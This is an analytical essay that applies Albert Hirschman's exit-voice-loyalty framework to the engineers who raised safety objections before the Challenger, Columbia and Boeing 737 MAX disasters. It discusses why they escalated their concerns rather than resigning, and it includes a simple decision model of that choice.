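# Exit Versus Voice: Why Dissenting Aerospace Engineers Escalated Instead of Quitting

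## The disasters, the dissenting engineers and the choice they faced

A person who objects to an organization's conduct can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit", or try to change what it does, which he called "voice". Social scientists have applied the framework from his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) to customers, voters, union members and employees. Three American aerospace disasters are a difficult test of it. Some engineers warned their superiors of danger before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, but as far as anyone knows, hardly any of them resigned in protest. Their reasons for staying matter beyond aerospace, because an outsider who sees no resignations may conclude that nobody inside was alarmed.

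### The three disasters and the people who dissented

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Each of its two booster rockets was built from stacked segments, and a pair of synthetic rubber rings, called O-rings, kept hot gas from escaping at each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a failed seal in one joint of the right-hand booster. It blamed a design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature. Rubber springs back into shape more slowly when cold, and a compressed O-ring was five times more responsive at 75 degrees Fahrenheit than at 30. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees, 15 degrees lower than at any earlier launch.

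The boosters came from Morton Thiokol, a private contractor with a plant outside Brigham City, Utah, and an $800 million NASA contract. The best-known dissenters, Roger Boisjoly, Bob Ebeling, Brian Russell and Allan McDonald, all worked for Thiokol. All four appear in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), a retrospective on the launch decision.

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the front edge of the left wing. At the end of the 16-day mission, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from within. A team from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, a shuttle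 contractor, had assessed the damage during the flight. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, was the main dissenter.

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), centers on flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. That sensor gave false readings on both flights, and MCAS then forced the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

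Ed Pierson, the most prominent dissenter in the committee's account of the factory, was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 assembly plant in Renton, Washington, and had no part in designing MCAS. The engineers who questioned MCAS appear in the record mostly through internal e-mails they wrote.

Engineers' employers affected where they could take an objection. A Thiokol engineer who got nowhere with his own management could in principle turn to NASA, the customer. A NASA engineer already worked for the customer, so he could turn only to the agency's leadership, Congress or the press. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated Boeing, but it had delegated part of its certification work to "authorized representatives", whom Boeing paid but who acted on the FAA's behalf, so for them telling the regulator was never clearly separate from telling the company.

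The time available differed even more. Thiokol had known since the second shuttle flight in 1981 that hot gas could get past an inner O-ring, but its engineers learned of the forecast of record cold only on the afternoon before the launch. For Columbia, about two weeks passed between the first sighting of the damage and re-entry. Boeing engineers had doubts about MCAS in June 2016, more than two years before the first crash. Resigning is easier to understand after years of worry than after a single afternoon, so the question of why the engineers did not quit is not quite the same in the three cases.

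### Exit, voice and the options between them

Suppose a hotel cook discovers that the kitchen manager puts new date labels on old meat. If the cook complains to the manager, that is *voice*. Hirschman defined voice broadly, as "any attempt at all to change" a bad situation instead of getting away from it (quoted in Heins, 2020), including everything from a private remark to a campaign to move public opinion. If the manager dismisses the complaint and the cook goes to the hotel's owner, a health inspector or a newspaper, that is *escalation*, which means taking an objection above one's own manager, or to a customer, regulator, legislature or the press. Escalation is a form of voice, usually a riskier one than complaining to the manager.

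The cook might instead leave because of the meat, which is *exit*, whereas leaving for better pay would only be a change of job. If he tells everyone that he is leaving for a shorter commute, he makes a *quiet exit*, since he never states his objection in public. If he tells the local paper why he is leaving, he makes a *protest resignation*, which combines exit with voice. In *Exit and voice*, a later dictionary entry, Hirschman (2008) made the general point that the two responses do not exclude each other.

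A cook may also keep cooking and say nothing. This is *silence*, which the phrase "exit or voice" leaves out, although it may well be what most people do. *Loyalty* is an attachment rather than an act. A cook who has spent ten years in the kitchen and is fond of the place will put off leaving, and in Hirschman's theory he will usually complain more too.

People move between these options. An engineer can object for a year, give up, stay silent for six months and then take a job elsewhere without talking to the press. The same engineer could count as a dissenter, a silent stayer or a quiet leaver, depending on the date.

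### Five explanations for staying

Five explanations could account for an engineer who objects and does not leave:

- A defined-benefit pension, which follows a formula of salary and years of service, usually penalizes people who go in mid-career.
- Specialized skills, such as a detailed knowledge of one company's rocket joints, are worth more to the present employer than to any other.
- In a one-employer town, a new job in the same line of work means selling the house and moving the family.
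- Professional identity can make an engineer feel that walking away from an unsolved problem is a kind of desertion.
- An engineer may believe that he or she can do more good inside, with access to the data and a seat in the meetings, than outside.

All five reasons for staying could apply to the same engineer, who may be a poor judge of which mattered most. Pensions, specialized skills and one-employer towns make leaving harder, so they would hold back even an engineer who had lost all hope of changing anything. Professional identity and the belief in doing good from inside would keep an engineer who could easily find another job.

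The difference matters because the known dissenters both stayed and spoke up. A large pension explains why they stayed, but it doesn't explain well why they spoke up, since people with much to lose by resigning usually also have much to lose by being fired, and so have reason to keep quiet. If money and geography were the only reasons engineers stayed, we would expect a great deal of silence and very little escalation. Identity and the belief that they could influence decisions from inside better explain why they did both, at least for the dissenters whose names are known.

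Engineers with specialized skills face a further difficulty in an industry with few customers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch*, Boisjoly said in 2003 that NASA had tried to blackball him from the industry, and he spent 17 years as a forensic engineer and a lecturer on engineering ethics. The blackballing claim rests on his recollection alone, without a response from NASA. If he was right, a single powerful customer could make both voice and exit damaging to an engineer's career, because the firms that might hire him depended on the organization he had offended.

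### Who is missing from the evidence

Most of what we know about these engineers comes from investigators and reporters who began their work after people had died. Investigators naturally interview people who were present and read what they wrote. The investigations were thorough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, and it took some statements off the record so that people connected with the shuttle could talk frankly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received an estimated 600,000 pages and conducted two dozen official interviews with current Boeing and FAA employees and others. Its staff also spoke with former employees and with whistleblowers who had come forward.

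This way of gathering evidence favors people who escalated, because they wrote memos, sent e-mails up the chain and spoke to others who could later serve as witnesses. An engineer who had the same doubts but told nobody left no trace, and one who took another job two years earlier without giving a reason is unlikely to be on any list of witnesses. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because whether a case comes to light is related to what one wants to measure.

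A made-up example illustrates how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 engineers doubt the safety of a design. Five escalate, 15 leave quietly and 80 stay silent. After the accident, investigators find all five who escalated, one of the 15 who left and four of the 80 who stayed silent. Even if every individual story is accurate, escalation is five times as common as exit among the ten doubters the public knows about, although exit was three times as common as escalation among all 100.

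There is some evidence of the engineers who stayed and kept quiet. When investigators asked members of Columbia's damage-assessment team why they had not been more vocal, the members said that raising contrary views about safety would have singled them out for possible ridicule by peers and managers. The board already had reason to interview them because they belonged to the team. Equally uneasy engineers who were further from the problem were less likely to be interviewed.

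The results of an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, suggest that uneasy employees far outnumbered the few who are publicly known. More than 520 people took part. Of the authorized representatives who answered, 39 percent believed that they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it in more than one situation. This is only rough evidence, because employees who felt pressure did not necessarily doubt MCAS, and the percentages do not show who complained to whom.

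Fear and neglect also leave gaps in the record. In February 1986, two Thiokol engineers described the launch decision to National Public Radio only on condition of anonymity. They feared for their jobs, and the company had ordered them not to talk, as Michigan Public recounts. Decades passed before the network could identify both. Pierson gave the FAA a list of current and former Boeing employees to interview, and the person at the top of it wanted to cooperate. By Pierson's account, the agency had still not contacted that person six months after it met with Pierson.

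The usual account of the Challenger disaster leaves out some documented dissenters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's own engineers judged the booster joint unacceptable early in the program, and that NASA did not accept their judgment. Any count of who stayed and who left should include these engineers as well as the four familiar dissenters from Thiokol.

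Witness accounts and formal records can both be poor guides to who said what before the Challenger launch. Two NASA managers took part in the same telephone conference with Thiokol on the afternoon before the launch. Judson Lovingood thought the company wanted a delay, while Stanley Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into, according to their testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The commission also found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of documents from the flight's readiness reviews, so those documents alone would give a historian no sign that anyone at Thiokol was worried.

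The cases are also selected by outcome, because investigators do not hold hearings about flights that return safely. Engineers may have resigned over designs that never failed, or that somebody repaired in time, and few people outside the company would have heard of it. The three cases are all disasters, so whatever the dissenters tried did not work, and this makes them a bad sample for judging how often voice succeeds.

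The claim that engineers escalated instead of quitting therefore describes only the known dissenters, not everyone who had doubts. The scarcity of known protest resignations is fairly good evidence that few occurred, because such resignations are public by definition and reporters had every reason to look for them after each disaster. The scarcity of known quiet exits is hardly evidence at all, since an inquiry would miss people who left quietly.

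## What the theory of exit and voice predicts

Hirschman began by asking how a firm's managers learn that their product has become worse, and what makes them fix it. Customers can stop buying, or they can complain. His 1970 book extends the question to schools, political parties, clubs and states, but has little about employees apart from some pages on government officials. Applying it to an engineer therefore takes some adjustment. Unlike a customer who gives up a brand of toothpaste and loses almost nothing, an engineer who resigns loses her salary, her colleagues and access to the machine that worries her.

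### Easy exit, loyalty and the price of leaving

Hirschman's first puzzle was why the Nigerian railway's service stayed poor when competition from trucks for long-distance freight should have forced it to improve. He argued that the shippers who would have complained most effectively switched to trucks, and that losing their revenue hardly affected the railway because it could fall back on public funds. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so easy exit weakens voice within an organization. Hirschman also remarked, according to an article in Washington Monthly, that the people who run a "lazy monopoly", a provider with few rivals and little drive to improve, can have an interest in giving uncomfortable critics a way out. The magazine's example is a bad school district that loses its most demanding parents to private schools.

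Suppose twenty engineers distrust a design, and the five with the best reputations could each find another job within a month. If those five leave, the company loses the objections its managers would have found hardest to dismiss. By Hirschman's argument, engineers should quit more and complain less where they can easily change jobs, and the reverse should hold where they cannot.

In a follow-up article that shares the title of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) found some support for this outside the workplace. In rural Italy before the First World War, provinces with little emigration had a high socialist vote and militant labor, while provinces with much emigration had neither. In Columbus, Ohio, black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status to respond to neighborhood problems with political action. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation,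 which made it harder for them to move. Neither comparison isolates the effect of exit. J. S. MacDonald, who conducted the Italian study, thought differences in land tenure and farm organization explained why some peasants organized and others left.

Exit also conveys less information than voice. Hirschman contrasted the detail in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". An engineer who explains which part fails, and under what load, gives her manager something to act on. If she resigns and cites family reasons, he learns only that he has a vacancy. He may not even notice a pattern of resignations. Hirschman pointed out that when dissatisfied customers circulate among equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none of them gets a warning. The same could happen among a handful of aerospace firms that hire each other's unhappy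 staff.

Hirschman argued that loyalty, which he distinguished from blind faith, delays exit and encourages voice. A loyal member stays because she expects that somebody, perhaps she herself, can still set things right, and staying gives her more reason to try. Her threat to leave also carries more weight because everyone knows she would not make it lightly. But Hirschman recognized that some loyal members fail to notice a decline or refuse to admit it, and so see nothing to complain about. Loyalty should therefore produce voice only in people who have recognized the problem.

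Some political scientists have questioned Hirschman's concept of loyalty. *Review Article* (Barry, 1974) objects that he used loyalty to explain whatever exit and voice could not, so that it could account for almost any behavior. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) defines loyal people as those who stay because they are powerless to do anything else, rather than because they hope to help. An outsider who knows only that an engineer kept her job cannot tell whether she was attached to the company or unable to leave.

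Hirschman also considered organizations that are hard to get into. Psychologists had found that people who go through a severe initiation tend to think better of the group afterwards, presumably because they do not want to have suffered for nothing. He accepted that such people would be slow to see the organization's faults. But once they could no longer deny the faults, he expected them to protest harder than members who had joined easily, because they had a greater stake in fixing the organization. If Hirschman was right, a young engineer who spent years qualifying for work on spacecraft would dissent late but with unusual force. This was only a conjecture. His book includes a design for an experiment to test it, but no results.

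Heavy penalties for leaving affect voice differently from a difficult entry. They keep people in, which should favor voice, but they also take away the threat of exit, which Hirschman thought was one of a member's strongest means of influence. Managers have no reason to fear that an engineer will leave if they know the penalties would stop her. If the penalties are severe enough, she may not dare to mention leaving at all.

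In the book, Hirschman had mostly treated exit as costless unless loyalty got in the way, and in 1974 he wrote that he had taken this too much for granted. His new example was a manufacturer that buys a specialized part. It spends time and money teaching a supplier what it needs and would have to do so again with a new one, so when trouble arises it has good reason to complain before switching. An engineer with firm-specific skills is in much the same position. Her knowledge loses value if she leaves, but her employer also has to train somebody else, so her threat to leave keeps some force. A pension that shrinks when she leaves in mid-career, by contrast, hurts only her. Two engineers who would lose equally much by leaving may therefore have very different bargaining power.

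Clark, Golder and Golder argue that voice depends almost entirely on the ability to leave. In their model, a government gives way only to citizens whom it needs and who could realistically go elsewhere. Hirschman pointed to a case that seems to show the opposite. In 1972 the Democratic Party nominated George McGovern for president at the urging of members far from the political center. A simple theory of exit would predict that these members were powerless because they had no other party to go to, but they got their way by using voice with special energy.

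How much an engineer's ability to quit matters depends on what her managers already know. If they understand the danger and have decided to accept it, they will probably change their minds only under pressure, and an engineer who cannot leave has little pressure to apply. But if they don't understand it, a clear explanation may be enough, whether or not she could find another job.

### Harms that people cannot leave behind

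Hirschman showed that full exit is sometimes impossible. A diner who dislikes a restaurant's cooking can escape it by eating elsewhere, but parents who move their child to a private school still live among people whom the public schools have taught badly. A *public evil* is a harm that a person still cares about or suffers from after leaving the organization that causes it. Anyone who objects to one can choose only between voice from inside the organization and voice from outside it.

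An aircraft that may crash is a public evil for the engineer who knows why. Resigning would end her part in the work, but the aircraft would keep flying with the same fault. She would still dread an accident, and she would no longer see the test data. Leaving solves the problem if she is troubled by her own complicity, but if she is troubled by the danger to the crew or the passengers, it helps only if it makes somebody else act.

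Hirschman further argued that a person who cares about the harm may stay for fear that things would get worse without her. She must believe that her presence makes a difference. Few customers of a large firm could believe that, but an engineer might have good reason to. If she is the only one who has examined a damaged part closely, her employer might have no one who can recognize the next warning once she leaves. The argument is much weaker if a colleague with the same knowledge and doubts would take over her work.

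Hirschman saw that, while ordinary customers become more likely to leave as a product gets worse, someone who stays to prevent a disaster becomes *less* likely to leave as it approaches, because her reason for staying grows with the danger. The most frightened engineers in a company could therefore be among the last to resign, so an absence of resignations may reflect alarm rather than calm.

In the 1974 article Hirschman gave another reason to expect voice when safety is at stake. He had first treated voice as a burden that takes time, effort and sometimes money, and that people would rather leave to others. Twenty engineers who know of a flaw can all stay silent because each expects another to speak. But the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 persuaded him that people sometimes value protest for its own sake. Working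 for a good policy can feel like the next best thing to having it. He concluded that voice has an advantage wherever the public interest is involved. Safety problems in cars "bring out voice", whereas people who dislike a car's styling buy another make.

Hirschman claimed this only for some people at some times, and his examples fit employees imperfectly. Most of the students who marched in 1970 were not protesting against their employers. His other main example, the large university investor, faced even less risk. When campaigners objected to companies that universities also disapproved of, the universities generally pressed the management instead of selling their shares. John Simon and two co-authors defended this preference in *The Ethical Investor* (1972), which grew out of discussions at Yale. They warned that selling shares tends to involve investors in "illusions about moral purity",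 and recommended it only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed. An engineer could reason the same way about resigning, but an endowment that votes against management does not risk losing its income.

### How staying to do good can fail

Hirschman made the argument for staying but distrusted it, because it is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a good position. In chapter 8 of the book, he discussed the American officials who had doubted the Vietnam War but remained in office. He found this strange because Americans had always thought well of exit, and immigrants had populated the country by leaving somewhere else. In 1974 he still thought resignation from the United States government had fallen into "excessive disuse".

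His main source was James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) argued that colleagues had neutralized the doubters by making them feel at home, which he called the domestication of dissenters. Soon after George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts, he became the in-house devil's advocate, and the others invited him from time to time to make his case. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had given the other side a fair hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too felt a sense of dignity and acceptance when his superior at the White House called him his "favorite dove".

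Hirschman explained why this treatment is so effective. Once a dissenter has a recognized role, his colleagues know in advance what he will say and can discount it. He enjoys being included in the discussions and comes to overestimate how much his presence matters. He can still object, but by agreeing to play the part as a member of the team, he gives up the threat to resign in protest, which was the one thing that might have worried the others.

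The same thing could easily happen in an engineering department. Everyone knows that one engineer worries about a particular valve. At each review, the chair asks for her view, she gives it, and somebody has an answer ready. The minutes record that the reviewers considered her concern. Her objection may even help the decision she opposes, because managers can truthfully tell a customer or a regulator that they heard a dissenting opinion.

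Thomson's second idea, the *effectiveness trap*, describes how people give way to keep their influence. He wrote that an official's most valuable asset in Washington was his "effectiveness", a blend of training, style and connections, and that the most ominous thing colleagues could whisper about a man was that he was losing it. So an official gave way on today's issue in order to have influence on a later one, and when the later issue arrived, he gave way again for the same reason. He could spend an entire career this way without using the influence he was preserving. Thomson saw the trap even among senior men of wealth and secure reputation, which suggests that fear for their livelihood was not the whole explanation.

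The trap discourages both voice and exit, keeping people from speaking as clearly or as often as they might inside the government and from resigning to speak outside it. The belief that one can do more good from inside therefore has no single effect on behavior. One engineer who holds it may write memo after memo, while another may say nothing for years because she is waiting for the right moment. The belief explains why both stayed, but it doesn't explain why only one spoke.

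Thomson also described how insiders lost the access that was supposed to justify staying. As an issue grew more sensitive, it moved up the bureaucracy, and harried senior generalists increasingly replaced the specialists. Some papers became too sensitive for the specialists even to read. Superiors also assigned doubters to soothe critics, thinking doubters would be good at it. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet entitled *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An engineer who stays in order to be present for important decisions should ask whether her managers will make them without her.

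The doubters may still have been right to stay. Thomson conceded that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the fall of 1966, when he did leave. He added that a British minister who resigns can return to Parliament and keep arguing there, but an American official has no such refuge, and "to exit is to lose even those marginal chances" of doing some good. Engineers who resign have no legislature to return to either, though they may find a place in a professional society or a university.

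Thomson was describing his own colleagues from memory, and he had no similar group of officials who resigned early to compare them with. His article shows how a dissenter can lose influence without noticing, but not how often that happens. Engineers also differ from diplomats in ways that may matter. A measurement is harder to dismiss than an opinion about Hanoi's intentions, and a launch date limits how long an engineer can save her influence. One way she can check whether she has fallen into the trap of saving influence she will never use is to try to name in advance the event that would make her go over her manager's head or leave.

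### Two decisions instead of one

Barry's most useful criticism was that the phrase "exit or voice" treats two separate decisions as one, whether to leave or stay and whether to speak or be silent. Separating them gives four possible courses of action.

| | Speaks | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Voice, including escalation | Silence |
| Leaves | Protest resignation | Quiet exit |

A low number of resignations can mean that engineers are complaining, but it can equally mean that they have given up and stayed silent. It would prove that they were complaining only if exit and voice were the only options, because every engineer who did not resign would then have to be using voice. Resignations can also hide dissent, because when engineers leave over a dispute without saying so, personnel files record ordinary turnover.

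Real cases do not always fit into one cell. In *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Adelman discusses James Mattis, who resigned as secretary of defense in December 2018 after serious disagreements with President Trump. His published resignation letter mentioned that their views differed, but he withheld direct criticism of the president until June 2020. For about eighteen months, his departure was somewhere between a protest resignation and a quiet exit.

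In *Exit, voice and loyalty*, Dowding, John and colleagues reviewed the research that grew out of Hirschman's scheme and found the results somewhat disappointing, given how perceptive the original idea was. They attributed this to the scheme being more complex than it looks. Writing the choices out as simple arithmetic at least makes the assumptions explicit.

### A small model of the choice

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not estimates of anything. An engineer believes that a design is dangerous, and she can stay and speak, resign in protest, or stay silent. Let *B* be the value she places on averting the harm. If she stays and speaks, her chance of averting it is *p* and speaking costs her *c*, in lost goodwill or a worse assignment. If she resigns in protest, her chance is *q*, publicity costs her *d*, and leaving the job costs her *e*. The three options are then worth:

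- staying and speaking: *p·B − c*
- protest resignation: *q·B − e − d*
- silence: 0

The table holds *B* at 100, *q* at 2 percent, and *c* and *d* at 1 each, and varies the chance that speaking from inside works and how much an engineer loses by leaving.

| Chance that inside voice works (*p*) | Cost of leaving (*e*) | Stay and speak | Protest resignation | Silence | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
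| 5% | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Stay and speak |
| 5% | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Stay and speak |
| 0.5% | 3 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | Silence |
| 0.5% | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | Protest resignation |

With these numbers, the engineer stays and speaks while she has a fair chance of being heard, even if she would lose nothing by leaving. She resigns only if speaking up has failed, or she expects it to fail, and she would lose little by leaving. If she has lost hope of being heard but would lose a lot by leaving, she stays and keeps silent.

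The table also suggests a sequence. An engineer may start out thinking she has a 5 percent chance, write several memos without effect, and lower her estimate to 0.5 percent. This moves her from the top half of the table to the bottom half, and what she does next depends on her savings, her skills and the local job market. An engineer with an afternoon to act, instead of a year, may never reach the bottom half.

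Much depends on the assumption that *q* is smaller than *p*. This seems reasonable for an unknown engineer who loses her access to the data on the day she leaves, but it could be wrong for a famous one whose resignation would be on the evening news. If leaving costs 3 and inside voice has a 5 percent chance, a protest resignation becomes the best choice only when its own chance exceeds 8 percent. If *B* rises from 100 to 10,000, as it might for an engineer thinking of several hundred passengers, the personal costs barely affect the calculation. She should then pick whichever course is more likely to work, and silence is never the best choice as long as either chance is above a few hundredths of a percent. An engineer who stays silent about a mortal danger therefore either puts her own losses on something like the same scale as the deaths, thinks that nothing she does will help, or is not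 really convinced that the danger exists.

The same arithmetic shows why a threat to resign is less believable when leaving is hard. Suppose that a believable threat would raise an engineer's chance of success inside the organization from 5 percent to 8 percent. If her manager refuses and leaving costs 3, resigning is worth −2 to her and backing down is worth 0, so he can ignore the threat. If leaving costs nothing, resigning is worth 1, and he has to take the threat seriously. Easy exit thus strengthens the voice of an engineer who stays, though it also makes others more likely to leave, as the availability of trucks did with the Nigerian shippers. Hirschman thought that organizations do best when exit is possible but not too easy, and he doubted that they could maintain that balance for long.

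His argument about public evils can be included by adding one more term. If the engineer believes that her departure would raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point, because no one else understands the part, resignation loses another 1, which cancels its advantage over silence in the bottom row of the table. The effectiveness trap is an overestimate of *p*. An engineer who believes that *p* is 5 percent when it is really 0.5 percent will keep speaking from inside, at a real value of −0.5, although leaving without a penalty would have been worth 1. If leaving carries a penalty of 3, the same mistake may do some good, because it keeps her talking when a more realistic colleague would have fallen silent, and this gives the passengers a small chance they would not otherwise have had.

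So far the model leaves out conscience. Suppose staying carries a guilt cost, *g*. If the guilt comes from *working there at all*, it lowers the value of staying, whether the engineer speaks or keeps quiet, and doesn't affect the value of resigning. In the third row of the table, where inside voice is hopeless and leaving costs 3, resignation overtakes silence once *g* exceeds 2. If the guilt comes only from *keeping quiet*, speaking relieves it. In the same row, she then speaks once *g* exceeds 0.5, even though she expects to fail and has no intention of leaving. Hirschman's protesters, who found the effort rewarding in itself, would also speak, since for them the cost of speaking is below zero. An engineer who feels a duty to report a danger will therefore tend to escalate, while one who feels a duty to have no part in it will tend to leave. Professional identity can also discourage leaving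 by making it feel like desertion, in which case it belongs in the cost of leaving.

Barry's fourth option, quiet exit, is worth −*e*, or −3 when the cost of leaving is 3, because it avoids the cost of publicity and has no chance of averting the harm. Without guilt, it beats silence only if the new job is better than the old one. But if the engineer feels a guilt cost of 4 for working there at all, and puts the chance of success at 0.5 percent whether she speaks from inside or resigns in protest, quiet exit is her best option. It is worth −3, compared with −3.5 for protest resignation, −4 for silence and −4.5 for staying and speaking, so she takes another job and tells nobody why. On these assumptions, an accident inquiry is least likely to find the people who feel most implicated and have the least hope that anyone will listen.

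## What the Challenger and Columbia engineers said and did

The dissenting engineers' writing from before the accidents is better evidence of their motives than their later statements, because they did not yet know how things would end, but there is much less of it. Most of their explanations come from testimony, lectures and interviews, some given within weeks of an accident and some thirty years later. These accounts are fuller and more quotable, but guilt, pride and repeated telling may have altered them.

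### A memo and a task force

Roger Boisjoly became worried in January 1985, when he inspected the boosters from a flight that had followed a cold spell in Florida. He found blackened grease between the O-rings of two joints, which meant that hot gas had got past the inner ring. Russell Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican describe the next twelve months in *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, a case study that relies heavily on the engineer's own papers. Arnie Thompson, who supervised work on the rocket motor cases, ran laboratory tests that supported the link between cold and the leaks.

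That July, after an inspection showed that a seal on another flight had never closed, Boisjoly wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that the same failure in a more critical joint could kill the crew, and he asked for a team to work on the problem. He marked the memo "Company Private". The copy at the Online Ethics Center shows that his manager added his own name in agreement. This was a very mild form of escalation, because Boisjoly had his manager's support in going above him and asked for staff rather than for NASA to ground the shuttle.

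He got part of what he wanted in August, when Lund announced a team of five full-time engineers, out of the 2,500 people Thiokol employed on the shuttle program. In early October the team asked Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the boosters, for more support. By Boisjoly's later account, Kilminster called the meeting a "good bullshit session". Bob Ebeling, a department manager on the team, appealed to Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project, in a memo he called a red flag. "HELP! The seal task force is constantly being delayed by every possible means," he wrote.

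Boisjoly also looked for help outside the company. He described the joint to about 130 specialists at an engineering conference that October, but NASA had told him to ask for suggestions without saying how urgent the problem was. He complied, and got no useful suggestions. This was a small example of the bargain James Thomson had described in Washington, in which a person softens an objection to keep being heard.

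The documents from that autumn show frustration, but also some reason for hope. Boisjoly complained in an activity report that senior managers took NASA's business for granted, but he also noted that NASA was sending an engineer to work alongside the team. His log for 24 October records that NASA staff thought the team needed more people and more authority. He could reasonably have expected NASA, as the customer, to force his company to act. On 13 January 1986 he wrote that tests the team had requested in September would take place two days later.

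Boisjoly's testimony may help explain why he might not have thought of resigning in those months. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that earlier tests had given him a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions within the range of previous flights. He was more critical a year later in *Ethical Decisions*, the introduction to a paper he presented in 1987, where he wrote that the events of 1985 should have stopped the flights or at least led to a ban on launches below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The testimony is earlier and probably better reflects what he thought at the time, although he had a motive to explain why he had gone along with the flights. If it is accurate, he believed he was repairing a serious defect in a shuttle that could fly safely in mild weather, and few engineers would resign in that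 situation.

### The night before the launch

Ebeling raised the alarm on 27 January after learning how cold the next morning would be. He called the engineers together and then telephoned McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald told him to bring in Lund because he wanted engineers rather than program managers to make the decision. McDonald also asked NASA's local manager to set up a telephone conference.

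Early in the evening, Lund adopted the engineers' view and recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had felt "very comfortable" with that. NASA's managers then attacked the recommendation. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had to say he had no data to do it with. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty.

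Boisjoly told the commission that during this break only he and Thompson kept arguing vigorously against the launch. Thompson got up, laid a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint once more. He stopped when he realized he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, then stopped too. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers decided to recommend the launch.

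Accounts of Ebeling's part differ. Michigan Public places him among the engineers who insisted during the break that the launch was too risky, but the Online Ethics Center says he did not confront management that night. Boisjoly's testimony, given a month later, fits the second version better. Ebeling's daughter Leslie, who also worked for Thiokol and rode to the plant with him the next morning, remembers him beating the dashboard and saying that everyone would die. If she and Boisjoly both remember correctly, Ebeling stayed silent in that room even though he believed the launch was dangerous.

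The engineers had one more chance to escalate. After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Brian Russell, a Thiokol program manager who had opposed the launch, told Michigan Public four decades later that his silence was his greatest source of guilt. He wished he had said, "There's a dissenting view here." NASA's managers had heard the engineers object earlier that evening, but nobody told them directly that the engineers still objected after Thiokol changed its position.

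Boisjoly told the commission that he had had his say and would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, so "there was no point in me doing anything any further". In his log that night, he wrote that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe and that he disagreed with parts of Kilminster's summary. He mentioned no plan to act, which is consistent with his testimony.

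Boisjoly put it differently in 1987, writing in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, another part of the same paper, that he had felt helpless once the managers ignored him. He also quoted Ben Powers, a NASA engineer who had told his own boss of his concern: "You don't override your chain of command." Helplessness and respect for a manager's rights are different motives. An engineer who feels helpless might call the launch director if he had the number, but one who thinks the decision belongs to his managers would not. Boisjoly's statements support both readings, and he may not have separated them himself. In the same text he endorsed an earlier writer's advice that engineers should use normal channels first and, when those fail, "whatever avenues we can find", though before the launch he had used only the normal channels.

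The two men also judged themselves differently. Three weeks after the accident, Ebeling said that he should have done more, and thirty years later he told the same reporter that God had "picked a loser" for the job. Boisjoly was in tears when he first spoke to a reporter that February. In April 1987, according to KERA News' *Remembering Roger Boisjoly*, he still asked himself whether he could have acted differently, but he said, "We were talking to the right people," meaning people with the power to stop the launch. Both men judged themselves by whether they could have argued better or longer, and neither suggested that he should have resigned.

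### McDonald's refusal to sign

When NASA asked for Thiokol's recommendation in writing, McDonald told Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, that he would not sign it and that it would have to come from the plant in Utah. The choice between exit and voice leaves out this kind of refusal. McDonald finished his notes on that night by 13 February 1986, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident printed them. They describe the refusal in one sentence.

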